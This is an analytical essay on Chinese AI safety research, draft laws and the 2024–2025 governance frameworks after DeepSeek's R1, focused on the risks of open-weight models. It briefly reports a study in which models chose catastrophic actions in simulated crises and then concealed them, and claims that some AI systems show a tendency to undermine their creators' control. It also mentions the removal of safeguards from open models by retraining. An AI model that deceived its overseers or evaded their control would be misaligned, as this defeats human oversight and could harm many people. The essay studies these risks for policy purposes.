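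The same report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity. CAICT gave loss of control over future human-level systems a medium-to-low priority. It considered the potential harm very high, but the near-term likelihood and technological maturity low. It still wanted long-term monitoring of the risk. Data leaks from chatbots got a medium priority because they were common but less severe.

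In 2024, CAICT wrote about both loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The new report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks at all, which surprised Concordia AI. This gap matters because the risk that models will help with biological weapons is one of the main reasons people give for keeping the weights of future models private. The omission could be a sign of retreat, but the subject is very unlikely to have been forbidden, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about these weapons before a large audience at WAIC in July. The report also covered cyberattacks in more depth than before.

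CAICT seems to have given its own safety tests a much smaller role in a separate report on AI governance. Ding had read half of that report for ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, and the only test results in that half concerned hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. All 15 models hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time. Most users have already noticed this fault, and it has little to do with whether the weights are public.

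### Monitoring the most dangerous abilities

Chinese institutions also began to track catastrophic risks across many models. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, along with a technical report on tests of 18 such models. The framework covers dangers including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should never cross. Under the framework, developers should suspend development or deployment of a model that crosses a red line. None of the 18 models tested crossed a red line.

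This is the closest Chinese safety research comes to a rule for withholding weights. But the framework applies to all general-purpose models and was not written as an argument against open ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the lab's technical report in February 2026.

Concordia AI launched its own monitoring platform in November 2025. It covers about 50 models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and compares the models' dangerous abilities with the strength of their safeguards. According to Concordia AI's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest risk score rose within a year by 31 per cent for hacking, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. DeepSeek's risk scores for hacking, biology and chemistry rose early in the year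 and then fell, while those of the GPT and Claude models stayed low.

Concordia AI also found that open-weight and closed models were generally similar in both ability and safety, although the most capable models were mostly closed. But the safety scores depend largely on how often a model refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to trick it, and someone with the weights can train those refusals away. An open model and a closed model with the same safety score may therefore carry very different risks. For an open model, the ability score is a better guide to what a determined criminal could get from it.

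The 2026 updates were more worrying. Concordia AI reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It presented a new version of the platform at WAIC in July, and in August it said that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. Concordia, a Beijing organisation that depends on good relations with Chinese institutions, was thus publishing stronger warnings a year and a half after R1 than it had at first.

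### Coverage in the Chinese press

Some of this work reached ordinary readers. Concordia AI lists the People's Daily, Xinhua's Economic Information Daily and the Shanghai technology newspaper IT Times among the outlets that covered its platform. By the end of the year, the People's Daily, which had celebrated R1, was reporting on a project that measures how dangerous models like DeepSeek's might be. The list doesn't show whether any of these articles mentioned DeepSeek's scores or the similarity between open and closed models.

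Faults in DeepSeek's software also made the news, at least in the specialist press. Anquan Neican, a Chinese cybersecurity website, reported a discovery by Peking University researchers that certain inputs could send R1 into an endless chain of reasoning. In March 2025, enough articles appeared about unprotected AI servers to prompt an entry in the international incident database run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Risks of Unprotected AI Large Models* (2025) repeats the articles' claim that nearly 90 per cent of such servers lacked proper safeguards, which matches Qi An Xin's finding from February.

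No Chinese newspaper is known to have covered the China Unicom or Beihang papers. Both were preprints in English, which limited their audience in China. Computer scientists everywhere normally use English preprints to publish quickly, so the language is not a sign that the researchers were hiding from Chinese readers. In the spring of 2025, a Chinese newspaper reader was much more likely to learn that a company had left its DeepSeek server without a password than that V3 had failed almost every disguised question in some categories.

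### Counting forums and papers

Concordia AI counts the WAIC forums on safety or governance each year, which gives a rough measure of interest in these topics before and after R1's release. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from its *2024 in Review* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from its *Special Edition* (2025).

| WAIC | Safety and governance forums | All forums | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 10 | 133 | 7.5% |
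| July 2024 | 15 | 107 | 14.0% |
| July 2025 | 16 | over 100 | under 16% |

The big increase came in 2024, before R1. The organisers had added a high-level meeting on AI governance that year, which helps to explain it. The share was lower in 2025 than in 2024 only if there were at least 115 forums, and it fell back to the 2023 level only if there were more than 210. If R1 had halved the organisers' interest in such forums, the expected number in 2025 would have been seven or eight, and the chance of 16 or more would have been about 1 in 200. This calculation is only a guide, because organisers don't choose forums at random, but a general collapse of interest in safety is very unlikely.

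At the 2025 conference, one of the main sessions was about safety for the first time. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that systems in charge of their own training could exceed human control. Alongside the conference, Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed a statement with foreign scientists saying that some AI systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' control. Both had defended open models, but this did not stop them from warning about AI in general. The conference's action plan asked for "technical safety guidelines for open source communities", but not for limits on what those communities may publish.

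The forum count has a serious weakness as a measure of debate over open weights, because Concordia AI classifies forums by words in their titles, such as "safety", "governance", "law" and "ethics". This method would include a session on AI and copyright law but miss one on open-source software that spent an hour on misuse. The count also reflects what officials want to discuss, since four government ministries help to organise WAIC. Other conferences can differ from WAIC. The Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, which central ministries also support, had no forums on AI safety or governance in 2023 or 2024.

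The number of Chinese research papers on the safety of frontier AI grew even faster, from about seven a month in 2023 to 18 a month in 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* had counted nearly 15 a month in the six months before May 2024. The number of research groups that regularly published on the subject rose from 11 to 24 between May and December. But the rate of publication was steady through 2024, and Concordia AI suspected that interest might be levelling off, so a flat rate in 2025 would not have been evidence that researchers were afraid to publish.

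For the first quarter of 2025, Concordia AI reported "a large number" of safety papers but gave no monthly figure. In one of them, researchers from Tsinghua and elsewhere ran 14,400 simulated decisions in situations such as wars and pandemics, and found that many models chose catastrophic actions and then tried to conceal them. But such research takes months, so work on many of that quarter's papers must have begun before R1 came out. Papers from late 2025 are a better test of whether R1's success discouraged anyone.

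A total also hides changes in small topics. Chinese researchers published about 18 papers a month in 2024, or roughly 200 over the year, and Concordia AI mentions two on preventing malicious fine-tuning. Without those two, the monthly average would have looked the same. The defences that Chinese universities published in the summer of 2025 are therefore more informative than the total, because they show that researchers were still working on malicious fine-tuning, the danger most specific to open weights.

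## Draft AI laws and policy scholarship before and after R1

China has no general AI law, but its legal scholars have written several drafts of one. Drafters have to decide who is responsible when someone downloads an open model and does harm with it. Two groups did so before R1 came out, and both favoured the developers of open models. One group published a new version two months after the release, which allows a fairly direct comparison of its drafts from before and after R1.

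### The drafts of 2023 and 2024

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, leads the group behind the Model AI Law. Version 1.0, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), had no exemption for open source and only encouraged universities, companies and others to build open-source platforms and communities. Its main instrument was a "negative list" of AI products and services that could do serious harm. Nobody could develop or offer anything on the list without a permit, and a company that did so risked a fine of up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue.

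Version 1.0 would also have required developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on, to stop serving companies that seriously broke the law and to let a mostly external body supervise their work. It did not forbid open release, but a company like DeepSeek would have found it hard to comply, because a developer can't stop serving someone who already has the weights. Regulators could also have prevented the release of powerful models by putting them on the negative list and refusing the permit.

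Proposals for separate open-source rules appeared in the spring of 2024. In March, the draft *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed exempting "free and open-source AI" from the law altogether. Six legal scholars and Cheng Ying, an engineer at CAICT, wrote the draft. It would also have required companies that knew, or should have known, that a customer was using their foundation model illegally to act or share liability for the damage, unless the model was open source.

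The exemption sets no limit on how powerful a model can be. The draft also sets strict rules for "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use. Developers of critical AI would have to assess its risks every year and prepare for emergencies, and its providers would have to register it. Read literally, the draft would exempt a free open-source model from all of these rules. The drafters may have meant the rules on critical AI to take priority, but nothing in the text provides for that. They also left "open source" undefined, so a court would have had to decide whether it covered a model like R1, whose training data is secret.

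The idea of a conditional exemption was already familiar. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved that month, also exempts free and open-source models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Cheng and others in the group discussed the Act in print in May.

Zhou's group was more careful. It presented version 2.0 of its model law on 16 April 2024, which Global Times reported under the headline *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The group's own summary, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), also mentions open-source rules. Zhou explained them in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a symposium that Yang Jianjun and seven other scholars published in a Beihang University journal in May 2024. Providers of free and open-source AI could have their liability reduced or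 waived "under certain conditions", which Zhou did not list. The draft also encouraged government agencies to buy open-source products that met national standards. It still required permits for AI on the negative list.

| Draft | Date | Treatment of open source | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law 1.0 | August 2023 | Encouragement of platforms and communities, no exemption | – |
| Separate scholars' proposal | March 2024 | Free and open-source AI outside the law, no joint liability for open foundation models | None stated |
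| Model AI Law 2.0 | April 2024 | Reduced or waived liability, preference in public purchasing | "Certain conditions" for liability, national standards for purchasing |
| Model AI Law 3.0 | March 2025 | New definition of open-source AI, easier use of copyrighted training data | Creators can opt out |

### Why the drafters favoured open models

Han Xuzhi, who worked on the March proposal, explained the exemption in the symposium. Han wrote that the law should exempt companies that release open models because they have no effective way to control what others do with them, and because extra duties would damage the open-source ecosystem, an important part of the industry.

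People who worry about open weights draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Because a developer loses control of a model on release, they want someone to check the model first. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Han asked whom the law should burden once a model is in circulation, and it is reasonable not to blame a company for acts it can no longer prevent. But the company could have prevented them by not releasing the weights, a choice Han did not discuss.

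Both drafts shift responsibility towards the people who adapt or use the model. This works well for hospitals and software companies, which can be found, can pay damages and have reputations to protect, but badly against an extremist who modifies a model in secret and does not fear a lawsuit.

The scholars' other reasons concerned China's position in the world. Cheng argued that China was still catching up and that blanket regulation could slow it down further, and recommended exempting open-source models from liability. Zhang Linghan, the first-named drafter of the March proposal, quoted Premier Li Qiang's 2023 remark that the greatest insecurity is not to develop. These arguments are patriotic in a sense, but they predate DeepSeek's success and reflect a belief that China was behind.

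The legal scholars did take AI's dangers into account. Yang Jianjun wanted safety to run through the whole law, and two contributors complained that risk prevention had become the "universal paradigm" of legal research on AI, at the expense of innovation. In 2024 Zhou Hui published an article on the safety risks of foundation models, *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*. He worried that companies lacked computing power for tests, found risks hard to assess and tended to favour their own interests. He wanted stronger pressure and incentives to make them manage these risks. This remedy suits models that the companies run themselves better than copies on other people's machines.

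Chinese legal scholars wrote a great deal about AI risk in 2024 and still proposed exempting open models. They proposed the broadest exemption ten months before R1's release, so R1 cannot have caused it.

### What changed in version 3.0

Zhou's group released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025, while local governments were still rushing to adopt DeepSeek. The group kept the permit system for high-risk uses, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025). The permit system was the part of the draft most likely to obstruct a powerful open model, so the drafters might have dropped it if enthusiasm for R1 had put them under strong pressure.

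The draft helped open-source developers mainly by letting them train models on copyrighted material from the internet unless its creators opted out. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) also describes a stronger "safe harbour", which would limit the liability of generative AI services when their output infringes someone's rights. The draft also added a definition of open-source AI, which matters because companies will want the privileges attached to that label for models that are only partly open.

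R1 may have influenced the copyright rule, since it had just shown what a Chinese open model could achieve. But the group had already begun to favour open source in version 2.0. The rule disadvantages writers and artists but does not affect the debate about misuse, so a scholar who wanted to keep dangerous weights private could support it.

Version 3.0 also added protections for employees who report serious potential harms, security risks or the deliberate distortion of a safety assessment. The draft would require companies and the central government to set up reporting channels, and it would penalize retaliation. In the same month, The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some of its researchers' travel. The article would protect a DeepSeek engineer who reported a serious danger. The drafters may not have had DeepSeek in mind, and Concordia AI sees a resemblance to draft legislation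 in California, but scholars under pressure to shield a national champion from criticism would have had little reason to add these protections.

Concordia AI also found that the new version did not greatly refine the earlier safety proposals, and mentions no new threshold for powerful open models. The drafters apparently thought their existing measures were enough. That view would have been easier to defend in 2023, before China had an open model of R1's quality. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues call the draft "anticipatory" and want regular checks on whether the rules still fit the technology. These checks could later lead to stricter rules for open models, or to looser ones, because they also cover rules that hinder innovation.

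These texts show what established scholars were willing to endorse publicly, but none is an official draft. Version 3.0 lists 30 names.

### A survey of open-source developers

People who work with open models had more doubts than one might expect from the drafts. Jia, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (*Open-Source AI*, 2025) surveyed users of ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing platform, over six days in July 2025. They received 1,136 valid responses and believe theirs was the first survey of its kind in China.

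Seventy per cent of respondents said they had joined the open-source community because they believed AI should be open. But when Jia and colleagues asked what most hindered companies from adopting open-source AI, the most common answer was unknown security risks, at 37 per cent. Another 36 per cent thought that AI was not open enough.

Asked why they would choose a closed model, 43 per cent of respondents mentioned better control of security risks, the most common reason. Only 32 per cent gave the same reason for choosing an open model, whereas 56 per cent mentioned its lower cost. About six in ten thought that openness made AI safer at least some of the time, but this was the least popular of the six benefits listed. Many of the Chinese developers who benefit most from openness were less sure of its safety than Fu Ying, who had told her audience in Paris that openness was the most effective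 way to prevent harm.

These doubts make it unlikely that a taboo had reached ordinary developers, because respondents expressed them in a survey on Alibaba's platform, whose users were unusually fond of open source, only six months after R1's release. But answering a survey takes less courage than publishing an article, so the same people might have been more guarded in public.

The survey is less informative about catastrophic misuse. The question about obstacles concerned industry adoption, and a manager who worries about "security risks" (安全风险) is probably thinking of leaked customer data or a hidden fault in the model. Respondents had no option mentioning weapons or the removal of safeguards. They also chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for Chinese developers in general.

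### How policy authors treated the risks

Jia and colleagues report these doubts openly but base little of their argument on them. They mainly argue that AI companies had treated progress as a contest over data and computing power, which left a few firms working in isolation. They regard DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as evidence that this approach has limits, and want open source to replace part of the competition with cooperation.

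One of their four lessons from China's experience and one of their five recommendations are about safety. They praise the community's ethics guidelines, reviews of model content and independent safety tests. They want to make safety part of the "open-source spirit" and treat it as a public good. In a single clause, they call the open release of frontier models a special challenge for safety governance. They name no specific misuse, such as a cyberattack, and propose no limit on release, but they warn that supporting open source should not mean letting it develop without order.

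The report's origins help explain this balance. Two of its eight authors work for AliResearch, Alibaba's research institute. Two Shanghai government agencies, including the local internet regulator, gave it official guidance. Xue Lan, who had defended open models on the Beijing panel in 2024, was one of four senior advisers. A report with these backers was unlikely to recommend that companies withhold their weights, and would have been just as unlikely to in 2024.

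The same team had presented a report at WAIC in July 2024 on AI safety as a global public good. Its report a year later, after R1, was about the value of open source. The change could be a subtle form of narrowing, in which researchers keep their views but choose more welcome topics. It could also be a normal response to a major event in their field. The team repeated its earlier idea about safety in the new report, so it had not abandoned that idea.

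Zheng and Li, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discuss the risks at greater length in their March 2025 article. Open and closed models each get a section that describes three groups of advantages and ends with the risks. The risks of openness include false information, the extraction of sensitive data, bias, and attackers who study public code for weaknesses. Zheng and Li also mention that companies may struggle to earn money from open models. They argue that closed models encourage monopoly, make outside evaluation difficult and may slow innovation.

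The article appeared in a leading state journal while celebration of R1 continued, and in it Zheng and Li asked for "cold thinking" about large models. They even quoted Lao Dongyan, the law professor whose social media account the authorities suspended. She warned that the AI industry would face systemic legal risk unless someone audited the sources of its training data. Zheng and Li did not discuss how easily a user can retrain a model to drop its refusals, or what would happen if a model could help with a biological weapon. They wanted the government to guard against serious risks while leaving companies free to choose between open and closed release.

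The editorial board of *Beijing Cultural Review* wrote a very different text. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* describes the journal as an influential platform for liberal intellectuals. The editors contrasted two paths for AI, arguing that American investors exaggerate the rivalry with China to protect their own profits and technological lead, while DeepSeek has shown that good models don't require enormous capital. They believed that locally run open models had eased widespread worries about privacy and security.

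The editors feared that AI would weaken work, ethics and people's ties to one another, and they mentioned online violence and political dysfunction in the West. But they blamed these dangers on capital and presented DeepSeek and socialism as part of the solution. They left readers to choose between AI in the hands of "runaway tech capital" and a model of AI "compatible with society".

Of all the policy writing from 2025, this essay fits the hypothesis best. It leaves very little room for someone who thinks both that American companies are greedy and that a powerful open model could help terrorists, because criticism of open release would sound like a defence of Silicon Valley. But the essay doesn't attack any Chinese critic. Jeffrey Ding, who edits ChinAI, found some of its comparisons too crude. His readers had chosen it for translation by a wide margin, probably because it was so forceful.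 It may be less typical of Chinese opinion than its fame abroad suggests.

All three texts discuss risk, but none deals with a capable model whose new owner deliberately removes its safeguards. Chinese engineers were working on this problem in the same year, so the subject was not off limits. The policy authors may have known little about that research, or may have thought the danger too remote to address.

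### Open source under the existing rules

By October 2025 Chinese scholars were presenting the favourable treatment of open models as a success. Zhu and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Tongji University's law school, assessed China's emerging AI rules in a Policy Forum article in *Science*. They concluded that the rules had been notably effective at encouraging open-source innovation while keeping risks under control, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025). The rules include exemptions for developers who upload a model to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and for purely academic use.

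These exemptions also predate R1. The generative AI rules of July 2023 cover services offered to the public in China, so a company that opens a chatbot to Chinese users must satisfy the regulator, while one that only publishes weights faces much less scrutiny. That makes sense if the main worry is what Chinese users read, but someone worried about misuse would want the checks to apply when weights are released.

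The claim that risks are under control is harder to assess than the claim about innovation. No catastrophe had followed the release of a Chinese open model by then, but none had followed the release of American ones either, under quite different rules. The absence of catastrophes could be due to good regulation or to the models' limited abilities.

The authors also had a stake in the answer. The names Zhu Yue and Fu Hongyu appear on both the *Science* article and Model AI Law 3.0's list of creators, and a Fu Hongyu of AliResearch helped write the Shanghai report. If these are the same people, as seems likely, three of the most visible texts on open-source policy in 2025 came partly from one small circle, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a national consensus.

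The courts were dividing responsibility in a similar way. In February 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a platform that offered small add-ons for an open image model, after users made pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman with them. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, the court expected the platform to prevent infringement because it had adapted the model for particular uses and made money from the results. The more a company changes and sells an open model, the more responsibility it seems to take on, with less attention on the original developer.

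The same article predicted that the era of lightly governed open-source AI was ending in China. It cited new rules on data security and calls at the Two Sessions in March for stronger laws. But those rules mostly concern companies that run AI services, and according to Zhu and colleagues, the exemptions for open release were still in place in October.

Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company 360, used the Two Sessions to praise DeepSeek's open-source strategy for helping to turn China from a follower in AI into a leader. His enthusiasm evidently did not stop 360 from publishing bad results for DeepSeek's models, since its AI security lab was among the institutions behind the Beihang test that same month.

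### Arguments that point towards limits

Several Chinese authors came close to arguing for restrictions on powerful open models in the first months after R1. On 5 February 2025, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, published an essay in *People's Tribune*, a journal under the People's Daily. According to Concordia AI, he wanted the government to treat existential risks from AI as a matter of national security and suggested an institution to coordinate safety work, possibly modeled on the American AI Safety Institute.

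Two months later Lu gave a talk at Alibaba, China's most prolific publisher of open models. He said that China and the United States both had an interest in keeping advanced AI out of the hands of "irresponsible actors". That goal, which echoes nuclear non-proliferation, is hard to reconcile with releasing open weights, though Concordia AI does not report that Lu said so.

In an article of 31 March, researchers at a think tank under the science ministry warned that people could use AI to design toxins, plan biological attacks or help a pathogen spread. They recommended a list of dual-use technologies and a register of the institutions and people who work with them. Such a register would be of little use for a model that anyone can run at home. Concordia AI's summary of the article mentions no recommendation about model weights.

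Alibaba itself suggested in April that licences for open-source AI may need stricter limits on use than those for ordinary software, depending on the model's abilities and risks. The suggestion appears in a safety report it published with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under the industry ministry. R1's MIT License contains no such limits, so the suggestion implies criticism of DeepSeek's choice, even if nobody intended it. Licence limits can influence companies that want to stay within the law, but they won't stop criminals.

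The question was also acceptable in scientific journals. In April 2025, the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal *Engineering* published *Open-Source Artificial Intelligence*, a news feature by Leslie (2025) with the subtitle "How Open? How Safe?" The article opens with scientists' disappointment that Google DeepMind had not published the code of AlphaFold3, its program for predicting protein structures.

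By June 2026, calls for strict regulation of AI in general were common enough for a legal essay to argue against them. *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, describes people who want early, strict and comprehensive rules, and warns against letting "risk anxiety" drive the law. It argues that a long list of dangers is a poor basis for legislation because AI systems differ so much in what they can do and where people use them. That objection could support a special rule for the most capable open models, since such a rule would depend on what a model can do.

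Liao and Zhang, also of Tongji University, made the most careful argument for keeping restrictions possible. They thought the European Union had regulated too strictly and missed a "golden window" for technological progress, and they wanted China to put incentives first. But they recommended an early-warning system for the risks of open source, and categories of regulation that would leave room for the "pendulum" to swing later. The index that lists their article gives no date, so the article cannot be used to compare writing before and after R1.

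Their position addresses a weakness in most Chinese defences of open models, which treat the question as permanently settled. Someone can agree that today's models are safe to release and still want the power to stop a future one. The government can act on a warning from tests before release, but if the warning is an attack carried out with a downloaded model, tighter rules will only affect later models. Liao and Zhang do not say which ability or test result should trigger the change. The question became more practical in 2026, when media reports, noted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, suggested that restrictions on access to Chinese open models might be coming.

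## The AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 and its 2025 revision

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a better guide to official thinking than the scholars' draft laws, none of which the government has adopted. A standards committee under China's internet regulator published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, four months before R1, and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, eight months after it. Experts working for the regulator became more willing to warn about open models once DeepSeek was famous. Version 1.0 recommends open source and never warns about it, whereas version 2.0 warns that criminals could retrain open models.

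### Who writes the framework

The committee is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it writes many of China's technical AI standards and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). When the government softened its rules on generative AI in 2023, TC260 wrote the detailed compliance requirements for companies.

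The acknowledgements in Version 2.0 list contributors from research labs, universities, technical organisations close to the government, and companies including Huawei and Alibaba. Alibaba publishes more open models than any other Chinese company, so it had a commercial reason to keep any warning about them mild.

The framework is not legally binding. The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" in its announcement, which the blog Geopolitechs translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to an American standards agency's voluntary guidelines on AI risk, but they expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October.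 Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

Sheehan and Singer think the warnings were meant mainly for a domestic audience, though both versions come with an official English translation and so could have been meant to impress foreigners. The CAC launched version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, and a week later China took a different AI initiative to the United Nations.

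### Open source in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) mentions open source once, as a way to make China's AI supply chain more secure. It warns that "certain countries" could disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools, and recommends sharing knowledge and making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms". Officials were therefore presenting openness as a defence against foreign pressure before DeepSeek released R1, and the commentators who praised DeepSeek on those grounds in 2025 were extending an existing argument.

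The framework does cover defects that spread from one model to another. Companies often build products by fine-tuning somebody else's foundation model, and the products may inherit its security flaws. This can happen with both open and closed models, and the framework does not distinguish between them. A table at the end matches each risk with countermeasures. For inherited flaws, it lists protecting a model from tampering while it runs and controlling its output of sensitive data, neither of which would find a flaw in the original model.

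The 2024 framework warned that AI could make cyberattacks easier and help non-experts design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credited it with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". But the framework never connected these dangers with downloadable weights. It discussed the theft of a model's parameters mostly as a problem for the owner, who might lose business secrets or end up with a model that someone had tampered with. It did not address what a thief could do to other people with a stolen model, which is the question that matters for open weights.

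This leaves out how publishing a model's weights affects the framework's countermeasures against weapons. One was to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training, which still offers some protection after a developer publishes the weights. Another was to trace how people use AI systems, which works only while a company runs the model itself.

The duties in version 1.0 have the same limitation. Developers should test their models regularly, write up the results and tell users which uses are prohibited. Companies that offer AI services should reserve the right to cut off customers who abuse them, but they cannot cut off someone running a downloaded copy. The framework also calls for registering AI systems above an unspecified level of computing and reasoning capacity, and for making models supplied abroad comply with export controls, a subject that became more important in 2026. It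 sets no separate duties for developers who release weights.

### What version 2.0 added

The preface to version 2.0 explains why the framework needed an update so soon. According to China Daily (2025), it describes recent breakthroughs as "beyond expectation", citing powerful reasoning models and the open release of efficient, lightweight models that made AI much easier to deploy. R1 and the smaller models DeepSeek published with it fit both descriptions. DeepSeek's success probably helped put the risks of open models on the drafters' agenda.

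Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 revision the "first authoritative discussion of risks from models with open weights" by the Chinese government. The drafters had already discussed the spread of defects in 2024, and in the revision they named open-source models as a source. A flaw in a popular base model could reach many products as other people fine-tune and deploy it.

The framework, issued under the CAC, also warned that open-source foundation models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Yoshua Bengio raised this danger in Paris, but most Chinese policy authors left it out of their articles in 2025.

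The framework calls for better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. This remedy is much weaker than the warning, and Sheehan and Singer find it unsatisfying. It also addresses only one of the two problems, because assessing inherited flaws will not stop a criminal who adds the harmful behaviour himself.

The framework proposes more concrete measures for other risks. Developers should again exclude sensitive data from training to keep weapons knowledge out of a model, and operators should have "circuit breakers" and a one-click way to stop a system that escapes human control. Both measures are less reliable when users can retrain the model and run it without the switch. The framework also mentions that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval, in which an AI system looks up documents before it answers. Excluding those documents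 from the training data doesn't help if the system can still find them elsewhere.

Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. These factors don't include whether anyone can download the weights. A modified model on a terrorist's own computer would not be widely used, though its purpose could still put it at a high risk level. The developer would not know the purpose or scale of that use when it published the original model.

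Version 2.0 also organizes its safety advice by stage, from development through deployment, operation and use, instead of listing it separately for developers, service providers and users as version 1.0 did. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures, such as checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and keeping logs during operation. Much of this work falls to companies that build on a model, as it did in the scholars' draft laws. Sheehan and Singer report no rule requiring developers to withhold the weights of a dangerous model.

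### Did caution retreat into technical documents?

The first official warning about open release came from a committee under the CAC, with Alibaba among the contributors. That would be surprising if R1's success had made it risky to criticise open release. On this evidence, R1's success did not narrow the debate among government experts, whose warnings became more specific after its release.

The warning about open models in version 2.0 was new. Version 1.0 had none, and hardly any experts gave one in public in 2024. There is therefore no sign that caution retreated from public debate into technical documents. This weakens one possible defence of the hypothesis, which is that few people read standards documents and that specialists perhaps went on warning each other while newspapers and public intellectuals fell silent.

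The document was also well publicized. The CAC released it at a national event and offered it for download in two languages. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, published a Chinese explainer that welcomed the attention to extreme risks, such as AI-designed weapons and uncontrollable behaviour. Two months later, China Daily was still covering the new version.

The warning about malicious models may still have reached few ordinary readers. China Daily's point that open release had lowered the barrier to using AI sounds like good news to most people. The passage that Sheehan and Singer quote from Hong is about weapons and loss of control, and doesn't mention open models. Version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks, so a journalist could have summarised it accurately in a short article and left out malicious models without being reluctant to criticise DeepSeek.

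A better objection is that Version 2.0 came out only in September 2025. From then on, a nervous author could quote it to justify a warning about open weights, but no such official document existed in February, when the celebration was at its height. A chill that lasted for a few months therefore remains possible. If authors had been waiting for permission, though, they should have published more warnings after September. CAICT's report on the dangers of open coding models did appear in November, but CAICT had run the tests in July, so it had not been waiting for the framework.

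The weak remedy for open models is the part of version 2.0 that best fits the hypothesis. Version 2.0 proposes specific measures for weapons knowledge and loss of control, but for open models it recommends only more assessment. Pride in DeepSeek or influence from Alibaba may have kept the drafters from going further. They may also have known of no technical fix that would work after release and been unwilling to recommend withholding the models. Version 1.0, written before R1 existed, offered even less on this point, so pride is not needed to explain the weak remedy.

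A change of drafters may explain some of the difference between the versions. China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, organised the work on version 2.0. Its staff deal with cyberattacks and may think of criminals sooner than other experts would. Version 2.0 also added many other subjects, including job losses, energy use and emotional dependence on chatbots, so open models were one of several subjects that had become more important in a year.

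### The theory of policy cycles

Sheehan and Singer had already given a reason to expect more official caution after R1. Their Carnegie Endowment study describes how China's leaders tighten control when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. It divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | China's view of its own AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
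| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
| From early 2025 | Strong again, after R1 | Weak | Undecided |

The second period illustrates the theory. Chinese companies led the world market for facial recognition, and the economy had recovered quickly from the first Covid lockdowns, so leaders thought they could safely discipline the industry. They stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing on the stock market, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and ordered recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy". Then ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind in language models, the economy slowed, and the same regulators began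 to compromise.

R1 restored the leaders' confidence, so by this logic it should have made restrictions on AI more likely. Under the hypothesis about DeepSeek, the same confidence made people less willing to discuss limits. Both could be true if officials planned controls while commentators kept quiet, but then official documents should have discussed limits more and public writing should have discussed them less.

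The theory has some weaknesses. It rests on three completed periods, only one of which was a crackdown, and almost any three periods can be made to fit a pattern afterwards. Sheehan and Singer write that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but in the first period growth was steady while China still saw itself as catching up. Their account also uses "control" mostly to mean control over information and companies, and a government can censor a chatbot more strictly without caring who downloads its weights.

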